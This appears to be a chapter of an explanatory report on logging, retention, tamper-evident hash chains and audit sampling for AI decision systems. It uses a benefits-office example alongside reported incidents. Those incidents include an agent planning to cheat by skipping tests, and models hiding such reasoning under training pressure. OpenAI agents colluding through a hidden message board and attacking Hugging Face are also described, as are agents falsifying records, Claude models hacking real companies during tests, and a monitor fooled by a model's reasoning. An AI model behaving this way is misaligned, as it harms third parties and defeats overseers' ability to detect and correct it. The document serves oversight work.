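Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this text because it can reveal a cause of failure that isn't visible in the final answer. In an evaluation of one of OpenAI's agents, for example, the reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code.

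A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. In research on OpenAI's models, training that strongly penalised reasoning about cheating could lead the models to hide the cheating. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning may therefore lose the evidence without stopping the behaviour.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate incriminating reasoning from harmless reasoning. A written plan to skip the tests, followed by tool calls that skip them, is strong evidence. A plausible explanation for a refusal is much weaker evidence, because the model might have written the same explanation whatever caused the refusal. If the agent that collects evidence for benefit claims wrote "earnings exceed the limit", an investigator should change the earnings and see whether the recommendation changes. The explanation gives her a possible cause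 to test, and the tool calls show what the agent did.

### Replaying a decision and explaining it

To replay a decision, an investigator runs the same input through the same versions and checks whether the result is the same. When she replays the porter's claim with reader 5.3, the system refuses him again. This confirms that the log contains enough to reproduce the refusal, but it doesn't explain why the refusal happened. To find the cause, she must change one thing at a time. Changing "fortnightly" to "four-weekly" raises the score from 0.58 to 0.77, and the system pays. Changing the server makes no difference.

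The invented benefits model always gives the same score for the same input, but language models often give different outputs because they usually choose each word partly at random. A program can send a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but OpenTelemetry says only that reusing a seed makes the same result "more likely". Different hardware, or different requests processed at the same time, can also change the output, as in Anthropic's compiler fault. Ezell and colleagues point out that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and software environment, and an AI company may have withdrawn both.

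Small differences accumulate when an agent takes many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of matching the original, the whole run will match only 36% of the time. Rare faults are also hard to reproduce. A fault that appears in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 replays, so even 100 clean replays do not prove that the original answer was sound.

An investigator can still compare how often each version makes the same error. Suppose the payslip reader were a language model, and she ran the porter's payslip 200 times through each version. If version 5.3 misread it 120 times and version 5.2 only twice, the update would be the likely cause. No rerun could prove what happened on 9 April, so she would also need the reader's original output in the log. If an agent had also searched the employer register, she should give the agent the recorded search result when rerunning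 it, because the porter may have changed jobs since then.

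## What is lost when logs are sampled, deleted or altered?

An investigator can replay the porter's claim only if the office still has an unaltered record of it. By the time he wins his appeal, the office may have discarded the record to save storage or deleted it to protect his privacy. If the record survives, the investigator also needs a reason to believe that nobody has changed it.

### Choosing traces at the start

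Google's tracing system, Dapper, recorded only about one request in 1,024, because tracing every request on a group of web search servers raised the average response time by 16.3%, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, 2010). Engineers call this method head sampling because the choice is made at the start of the request, before anyone knows how it will turn out.

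When logs are sampled, all the programs that handle a request must either keep or drop their records of it together. Suppose each benefit claim leaves one record in each of three programs, and each program independently keeps a random 1% of its records. The chance that all three records of a claim survive is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

| For 1,000,000 claims | Each program chooses separately | One choice per trace |
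|---|---|---|
| Records kept | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Claims with all three records | 1 | 10,000 |
| Claims with two records | About 300 | 0 |
| Claims with one record | About 29,400 | 0 |

Both methods use the same storage, but the first leaves the office with a single complete trace.

The programs can all make the same choice about a trace without communicating. When Dapper collected its records, it used a formula to turn each trace number into a value between 0 and 1. The values are spread like random numbers, but a given trace number always produces the same one. If every program keeps a record only when the value is below 0.01, they all keep or all discard the porter's trace. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes this as the most common form of head sampling.

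Google's engineers could discard most traces because they were looking for patterns that occurred thousands of times, such as a slow connection between two services. The benefits office is looking for 1,000 renters among a million claimants. At Google's rate, it would expect to keep one renter's trace, and there is a 38% chance that it would keep none. If it kept 1% of all traces, it would have about ten from the renters. Multiplying by 100 would give an estimate of 1,000 affected renters, although chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 400 to 1,700. The office could not identify the other 990, and if one of the 1,000 appealed, there would be a 99% chance that her trace no longer existed.

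The office has little technical reason to sample, because a million claims a month is an average of only one every 2.6 seconds. Sigelman and colleagues thought that services with dozens of requests per second could trace every one, and OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces per second.

### Choosing traces at the end

Tail sampling waits until a trace is complete or nearly complete before deciding whether to keep it, so the operator can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. This is harder to run because the sampler must hold all the traces while it waits. OpenTelemetry warns that a busy system may need dozens or even hundreds of machines, and that an overloaded sampler may have to fall back on a simpler method.

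The usual rules for tail sampling select traces with errors or long delays, so they miss failures that show neither. The renter's claim took one second and caused no error message, so a tail sampler would treat it as a success. Suppose 5,000 of the month's claims cause an error message or take too long, and the office keeps all of these plus a random 1% of the rest. It stores about 15,000 traces, including only about ten of the 1,000 renters' traces. Those ten come from the random sample, so the office would have none if it kept only the errors and the slow claims.

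The sampler also can't wait for the real outcome, because a software trace ends when the last program finishes. The renter's case ended with an appeal 108 days after the refusal.

Better sampling rules can preserve the traces of some silent failures. OpenTelemetry suggests keeping more traces from newly deployed services. If the office applied this idea to its forms and kept the trace of every claim made through version 7, it would have all the renters' traces. It could also keep the trace of every refusal, since wrongly refused claimants are the most likely to need their records later. But each rule depends on someone guessing what kind of failure might occur, so the office should also keep a random share of all other traces. It must record the chance of selection with each trace, as Dapper does.

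### What complete logs cost to store

Storage needs depend mainly on whether the system produces a few short records or a long transcript. The table below assumes 10 KB for a short decision, 5 MB for an agent's transcript and a storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

| What the office keeps for 1,000,000 cases a month | Added each month | Stored after a year | Monthly bill after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
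| Short record of every decision | 10 GB | 120 GB | $2.40 |
| Full agent transcript of every case | 5 TB | 60 TB | $1,200 |
| Short record of every case, plus 1% of transcripts | 60 GB | 720 GB | $14.40 |

Real bills would be higher, because the office would also want backups and a searchable index. Dapper's index took up only 26% less space than the traces. Storing photographs of payslips would add to the bill too. Even so, storage cost is a poor reason to discard short records about people's benefits.

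Transcripts take 500 times as much space, so sampling them makes more sense. Under the arrangement in the last row, if an audit reveals a fault, the office can still list every affected case by version number, which is the most important use of the log. It can read the full transcript for only one in a hundred of those cases.

An average span in Dapper, Google's tracing system, took only 426 bytes, but Google's servers produced more than a terabyte of traces a day even after sampling. Recording every request would have produced roughly a thousand times as much. Users wanted to keep the traces for at least two weeks, which was long enough to investigate many performance problems but would be too short for most appeals.

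### Failures that outlast the log

Apart from meeting any legal minimum, a retention period should be longer than the time failures take to surface, which varies widely. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

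| Failure | Time from first cases to discovery or explanation | First cases still in a 30-day log? | In a 90-day log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update | 3 days | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days | Yes | Yes |
| Claude's misrouted requests, 2025 | 43 days | No | Yes |
| The renter's refusal | 108 days | No | No |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | 22 months | No | No |

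A log that covers only the most recent part of a continuing fault can still reveal the cause. Suppose the faulty form went into use on 1 March and the office investigated when the renter won her appeal on 19 June. By then, the system would have wrongly refused about 3,600 renters. A 90-day log would contain about 3,000 of them and a 30-day log about 1,000. Either would be enough to find the error in the form, but the office could not use it to find the first renters it refused, who had gone without the money longest.

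Short retention also makes it hard to date a fault. If every renter's claim in a 30-day log has the same error, the investigator knows only that the fault is at least 30 days old, and she has no normal period to compare with the faulty one.

### The case for deleting

The benefits log contains people's rents, wages and family circumstances, and a chatbot's log may contain their illnesses or debts. Anyone who steals the log can harm the people in it, and keeping it for longer puts more people at risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned in court that keeping logs for longer, especially chats that users had deleted, would create new risks of data breaches.

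People inside the organisation, or working for it, can misuse a log too. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Sending conversations to outside reviewers is also a common way to audit a chatbot, so the complaint applies to some safety work.

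OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the company's usual retention periods. OpenAI schedules chats that users delete for permanent deletion within 30 days, and removes business customers' API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never logs their inputs or outputs. It can keep other data beyond 30 days for legal or security reasons.

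Zero retention protects confidential text from theft, curious staff and court orders, but it means that only the customer can keep a record. If the benefits office used such a service to read payslips and kept no log of its own, nobody could check later whether the model had misread "four-weekly". OpenAI also could not search old answers to find out whether the same error had affected other customers.

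As one compromise, the office could keep part of the evidence by replacing names and claim numbers with codes, known as pseudonyms, and storing the list that links the codes to people in a separate system. Investigators could then compare claims without knowing whose they were, and consult the list only to contact the people affected. Codes protect people only partly, but if the office destroys the list to protect them better, it can no longer write to the people it wronged.

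Restricting who can open the log works well for evidence that people seldom need, but it slows an urgent investigation, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025.

A third option is to delete the individual records and keep summaries. A monthly table of pay periods for each version of the payslip reader would still show years later that version 5.3 had stopped recognising four-weekly pay. The table would contain no names, but it also couldn't be used to identify who had lost money.

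The office could combine these options according to the age of the records. It might keep full records until people can no longer appeal, then coded records with only the main fields for several years, and after that only the monthly counts. It would also need a way to suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspected a fault, or it would lose another day's evidence each day the investigation continued.

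### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. OpenAI argues that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. ChatGPT's answers are evidence in the case because they may show whether the chatbot competes with the newspaper's articles. OpenAI was deleting some of these answers under its ordinary rules.

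In spring 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. It applied "on a going forward basis", so it could not recover what OpenAI had already deleted. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

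The two sides later agreed to end the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already preserved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving logs for accounts associated with dozens of listed websites. OpenAI says it stores the preserved chats separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open them.

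The parties also disagreed about how many chats the publishers could examine. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had estimated that preparing 20 million logs would take about 12 weeks and 120 million about 36, because staff had to retrieve the data from an offline system. OpenAI also cited a computer scientist, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered a sample of 20 million statistically valid.

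In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample for the publishers' works and hand over only the matching chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. The court found that chats without any copied text also matter to the fair use defence, because they show what people use ChatGPT for. It recognised that users had a sincere interest in privacy but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and existing limits on the use of evidence protected them adequately.

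The publishers would also need the unmatched chats to calculate how often articles were reproduced. If 2,000 chats in the sample reproduced articles, the publishers could calculate a rate of one in 10,000, which they could not do with the matching chats alone. A keyword search might also miss an answer that closely paraphrased an article. But the publishers gained this evidence to the detriment of millions of people who were not asked.

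OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied with the order and limited the publishers' ability to copy or print the data. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for obstructing evidence (Ray, 2026, *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*). They accuse it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The sanctions could bar it from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Rijo reported on 2 November 2026 that the judge had not yet decided whether OpenAI's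 copying was fair use.

OpenAI has in turn accused the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. A court can order searches and question witnesses to settle such accusations. Outside a court, people who rely on a log need another way to detect missing or altered entries.

### How a log can reveal changes

The simplest way to make deletions detectable is to number the entries. If the log goes from 316 to 318, entry 317 is missing. But numbering does not show whether someone has changed an entry's contents, and anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also renumber it.

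A hash gives stronger protection. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hash 1 = H(entry 1)

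hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

Here H is the hash function. Suppose an official changes the rent in entry 2 from 180 to 780 to hide the fault in the form. Hash 2 changes, so hash 3 and every later hash change too. The last hash of the day therefore depends on everything in that day's log.

The official could recalculate all the later hashes, which takes a computer seconds. To prevent this, the office must send the last hash every evening to someone outside its control, such as an independent auditor. If anyone changes an older entry after that, the recalculated hash will no longer match the auditor's copy. The auditor can detect the change without holding any claimant's data, but needs a backup of the log to recover the original entry.

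A chain is slow to check if someone wants to verify only one entry. A claimant near the start of a million-entry log would need nearly a million later hashes to confirm that hers belongs to it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The office hashes each entry separately.
2. It hashes A's and B's hashes together to make AB, and C's and D's to make CD.
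3. It hashes AB and CD together to make a single hash, the root, and gives this to the auditor.

To prove that C is in the log, the office gives C's owner two hashes, D's and AB. She hashes her entry, combines that hash with D's to get CD, then combines CD with AB. If the final hash matches the auditor's root, the log contains her entry exactly as she has it.

The proof that an entry is in the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty doublings take a log from one entry to about a million, so the proof for a log that size needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's, with new entries only at the end.

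Hashes also let the office delete personal data without breaking the log. It can remove an old entry and keep its hash, and every other proof will still work. It should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number with the entry. Otherwise, someone who knew the rest of an entry could work out the rent by trying likely amounts until the hash matched.

### What the hashes do not prove

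None of these methods shows that an entry is true. If the payslip reader records a four-weekly payslip as "fortnightly", the hash can reveal later changes to that entry but not the original mistake.

Sequence numbers, hash chains and Merkle trees cannot show that the system recorded everything. If a program loses 300 claims before logging them, the log will still have consecutive numbers, an intact chain and a valid root. The office would need its separate list of arrivals to find the missing claims, although a claimant with a receipt could ask for proof that her claim was logged.

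An operator could also keep two versions of the log and give two auditors different roots. Each auditor's version would pass every test, so they would have to compare roots to discover the deception.

### Investigating OpenAI's agents from their logs

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

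The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and published their report on 26 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of these entries were fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries made about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators used AI agents to search it. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the total includes the analysis of the message board. Storing a 20 MB transcript for a year costs about half a cent at the price assumed above. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time.

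The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts selected for signs of intrusion, much as a tail sampler keeps only errors. From these, the investigators could not tell how many agents had used the board without joining the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, including some from the first set. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit.

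The investigators tested how complete this collection of transcripts was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted, so the collection covered only a little over 90% of what those agents had done on the board. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

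Agents had used another message board in June, but its messages were erased on 6 July when OpenAI replaced the software store that contained it while dealing with a security problem. The investigators learned something about this earlier board from a surviving transcript.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry. It set the dates and agreed the questions, which did not cover its own investigation or its planned repairs. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that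 their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the report.

The investigators found that agents had falsified some records in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. They detected no successful attempt to delete or rewrite older records, but could not rule one out.

A system should therefore be unable to alter or delete its main record. A separate program can copy every message and tool call that passes between the agent and other software, and send the copy to storage that accepts new entries but refuses changes. The agent needs no password for that storage. If outsiders have to trust the log of an organisation under investigation, the organisation should be unable to alter or delete it either. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had, but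 they had no hashes fixed at the time of the events to check the transcripts against.

Even a protected recorder captures only what passes through it. Some of OpenAI's agents exchanged files through outside services, and the copy of the message board contained none of those exchanges.

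## How many decisions must be checked at random to catch a rare failure?

Even with a complete log, officials can check only a small share of decisions against ground truth. How many they need to check depends on what they want to learn. If a failure affects one claim in 1,000, as the misread rents do, 3,000 random checks will very probably include at least one example. Even a rough estimate of how common the failure is takes about five times as many checks, as does detecting a small rise in the overall error rate.

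### Finding at least one case

Suppose a share p of all claims has the failure. A randomly chosen claim is free of it with probability 1 − p. Officials who check n claims miss the failure only if all n are free of it, which has a probability of (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the renters, p is 0.001. With 1,000 checks, (1 − p)^n is 0.37, so the detection probability is 63%. With 3,000 checks it is 95%.

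| Base rate of the failure | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. To catch a failure that occurs at a given rate, an agency that decides ten million claims a month needs no more checks than one that decides a million, although the failure would harm ten times as many people.

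A single misread rent looks like any other error, so officials may need to find several before they see a pattern. To have a 95% chance of finding at least three, they would need to check about 6,300 decisions, and they would also find about 120 other errors.

The formula also assumes that officials recognise the failure whenever they see it. If they notice only half of the misread rents, the effective base rate is 0.05%, and they need about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of noticing one.

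### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the officials check 3,000 claims and find no misread rents. The failure could still exist, so the useful question is how common it could be. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. This gives the rule of three:

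highest plausible rate after n checks without a failure = 3 / n

For 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.1%. In a system that makes ten million decisions, that would still allow 10,000 failures.

The rule means that if the rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean sample of this size would occur at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%. An auditor who already had good reason to suspect the form should be less reassured by a clean sample than one making a routine check.

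If the officials find one case in 3,000 checks, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, they would need to make 300,000 checks without finding any.

### Estimating how common a failure is

An estimate from a random sample has a margin of error, which for a 95% confidence level is approximately:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 checks and an error rate of 2%, the margin is about 0.9 percentage points, so the officials can say only that the system probably gets between 11,000 and 29,000 of the month's million claims wrong. Reducing the margin to half a point takes about 3,000 checks, and reducing it to a quarter of a point takes about 12,000, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of checks.

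A margin of half a percentage point is too wide to be useful for a failure that affects only 0.1% of claims. The officials would need about 15,400 checks even to place the rate between 0.05% and 0.15%. They would expect to find only about 15 cases, and most of the uncertainty comes from chance variation in that small count.

### Noticing a rise

The update that made the benefits system misread four-weekly payslips raised the overall error rate from 2.00% to 2.29%. To detect the rise from random checks, the officials need to decide how many errors should set off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real rises but also causes more false alarms. A common compromise is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, which means the alarm sounds in 5% of months if the error rate hasn't changed and in 80% of months if it has risen to 2.29%.

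The number of checks this requires is approximately:

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.0200 and 0.0229, n is about 15,000.

In a normal month, the officials would find about 300 errors in 15,000 checks, with a standard deviation of 17. They could set the alarm at 329 errors. After the faulty update, they would find about 344 errors a month on average, enough to set off the alarm in roughly four months out of five.

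With the 1,000 checks a month they make now, the officials would have to set the alarm at 28 errors. The update raises the monthly average only from 20 errors to 23, so the alarm would sound in about one month in six. If the officials pooled their monthly samples instead, they would need 15 months to collect 15,000 checks, and the system would make about 43,500 extra wrong decisions in that time.

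But the same 1,000 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of the extra errors, and include three on average. If the officials recorded the cause of each error, three misread four-weekly payslips would be easy to notice, because normally there would be almost none.

The estimate of 15,000 checks assumes the officials know the old rate is exactly 2.00%. If they have to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, chance affects both figures, and they need about 31,000 checks in each period. Testing many figures also produces more false alarms. An office that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of 20 regions every month would expect one false alarm a month.

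### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic decided to look for similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its transcripts on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Each run is a single attempt by a model at a test.

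Claude's task in the tests was to break into an invented company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests. In six runs, Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

Four of the six runs were part of one incident, in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one. The other two runs were separate incidents. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the other, an internal research model broke into a company's web application after scanning about 9,000 targets.

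Anthropic searched all the runs. If it had instead checked a random share f of them, each affected run would have had a probability of 1 − f of being left out, so the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − (1 − f)^6.

| Share of runs checked | Runs checked | Chance of including any affected run | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
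| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39.3% | 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 97.5% | 137,500 | Almost 100% | 95% |

(The formula for a small sample would give about 70,400 runs instead of 55,400, because it allows an auditor to draw the same run twice.)

Finding all three incidents requires checking nearly all the runs because two of the incidents appear in only one run each. A random sample containing a fraction f of the runs includes both of those runs with a probability of about f², and it must also include at least one of the four Opus runs. Random sampling is more likely to catch a frequent failure than a rare but serious one. A 10% sample would have a 34% chance of including the Opus incident but only a 10% chance of including the Mythos 5 run, whose behaviour Anthropic later found the most concerning.

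The six affected runs make up 0.004% of those reviewed, but this is not a failure rate for Claude because, as BTW Media points out, the runs differed in model, test, configuration and opportunity. A model that could not complete its task and had found an open connection was probably far more likely than average to attack a real system.

#### How long the failures went unnoticed

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months or more before Anthropic found it. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could ask a new question about old runs because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the April transcripts would have been gone.

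Sampling was part of the reason for the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests, in some cases in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. It does not give the sample size. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, welcomed the review but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

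#### The incident outside the search

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The July review had relied on AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and the agents missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found this set in August, more than six months after the January run, while gathering transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate.

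Anthropic's wording implies, but does not state, that the missed runs were not among the 141,006. If so, the calculations above still hold for the reviewed runs, but no sample of those runs, however large, could have found the fourth incident. If the January run was among the 141,006, the results change little. A 95% chance of including at least one of the seven affected runs would require about 49,100 checks, and a 95% chance of including all four incidents would require checking 98.3% of the runs.

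Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample would have needed about 167 million of these 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could carry out a search on this scale.

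Even a monitor that reads every transcript can miss failures. Anthropic tested an existing monitor, different from the one used in the wider search, on the transcripts of the first three incidents. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them.

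The result of a search also depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases that the company considers much less severe. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that, according to the police department, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September. A search that found no other break-ins as severe as the four could not rule out false tips.

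### When the checks are not independent

In all four runs, Opus attempted the same test, with the same misleading company name, and attacked the same target. The runs are therefore weaker evidence of how often Claude attacks real systems than four unrelated attacks would be. Requests to a chatbot can also be related, as they were during Anthropic's "sticky" misrouting in 2025.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, requests from the same session are no more alike than requests from different sessions, and if ρ is 1, either all the requests in a session fail or none do. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and ρ is 0.5. If one answer in a session is wrong, any other answer in that session has a 51% chance of being wrong too.

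An auditor who checks 20 answers from each of 50 sessions has checked 1,000 answers but learned much less than 1,000 separate sessions would have shown. To see how much less, take a session with m answers and let σ² be the variance of a single answer, a measure of how much it varies by chance. If the answers were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/m. But each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers adds ρσ² to the variance of the total, so the variance of the average becomes:

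(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last part, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. With 20 answers per session (m) and a correlation of 0.5 (ρ), it is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 1,000 answers therefore carry about as much information as 95 independent ones (1,000 / 10.5).

| Answers checked per session | Sessions | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 10.5 | 95 |
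| 5 | 200 | 3 | 333 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.5 | 667 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The margin of error for the first row is more than three times as wide as for the last. A sample with no failures is also much weaker evidence that failures are rare. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent answers without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%, but if the answers came from 50 sessions, the limit would be roughly 3%.

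The problem arises when the auditor selects whole sessions, or when log sampling has kept only whole sessions. If she picks 1,000 answers at random from a million spread over 50,000 sessions, nearly all of them will come from different sessions, and she can ignore the design effect. But she may have to read the earlier messages in each session to judge a single answer. Checking other answers in the same session would then take little extra work, so checking a few answers from each of many sessions may be the best use of her time.

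She can estimate ρ from a pilot audit by counting how often two answers from the same session are both wrong. If she has no estimate, she can count each session as a single check. This assumes ρ is 1, the most cautious value, and gives a limit of about 6% after 50 sessions without a failure.

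## Where should a limited number of checks be spent?

If an official takes five minutes to check a claim, checking all 1,000,000 would take about 83,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for nearly 600 people. Checking 1,000 would take 83 hours. The office has to decide how many claims to check and which ones.

### What checking costs and what it saves

Looking for failures costs money, but finding them late does harm:

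total cost = storage + reading + following up false alarms + harm done before detection

Suppose an official's time costs £30 an hour, so a check costs £2.50 and a false alarm, which takes 100 hours to investigate, costs £3,000. Suppose also that each wrong decision costs a claimant £500. Storing short records costs only a few pounds a month. The table shows how two sizes of random audit would perform after the update that misreads four-weekly payslips. The alarm sounds in about one month in six with 1,000 checks and in four months out of five with 15,000.

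| Random checks a month | Monthly cost of reading | Average time until the alarm | Harm to claimants by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £2,500 | 6 months | £8.7 million |
| 15,000 | £37,500 | 1.25 months | £1.8 million |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, false alarms add an average of £150 a month in both cases. The larger audit costs £420,000 more a year and prevents £6.9 million of harm per fault, so it is worthwhile if such faults occur more than once in 16 years. But the office pays for the checks and claimants suffer the harm, so an office that considers only its own budget will check too little.

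False alarms matter more when the office tests many figures. If it tested 20 regions separately, it could expect one false alarm a month, which would cost more than its 1,000 checks.

### Checking groups separately

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the cases into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose officials check 500 of the 5,000 claims from people paid every four weeks and 500 of the other 995,000. If the error rates are 60% and 2%, they find 300 errors in the small group and 10 in the large one. Together that is 310 errors in 1,000 checks, or 31%, which is far too high because half the checks went to 0.5% of the claims. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all claims gives the correct overall rate, 2.29%.

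Ten checks in the small group would have been enough to reveal the fault. They would have found six errors on average, instead of the usual 0.2. If the officials had treated three or more errors as an alarm, they would have caught the fault 99% of the time and had a false alarm less than once in 1,000 times. Noticing the same fault through the overall error rate took about 15,000 random checks.

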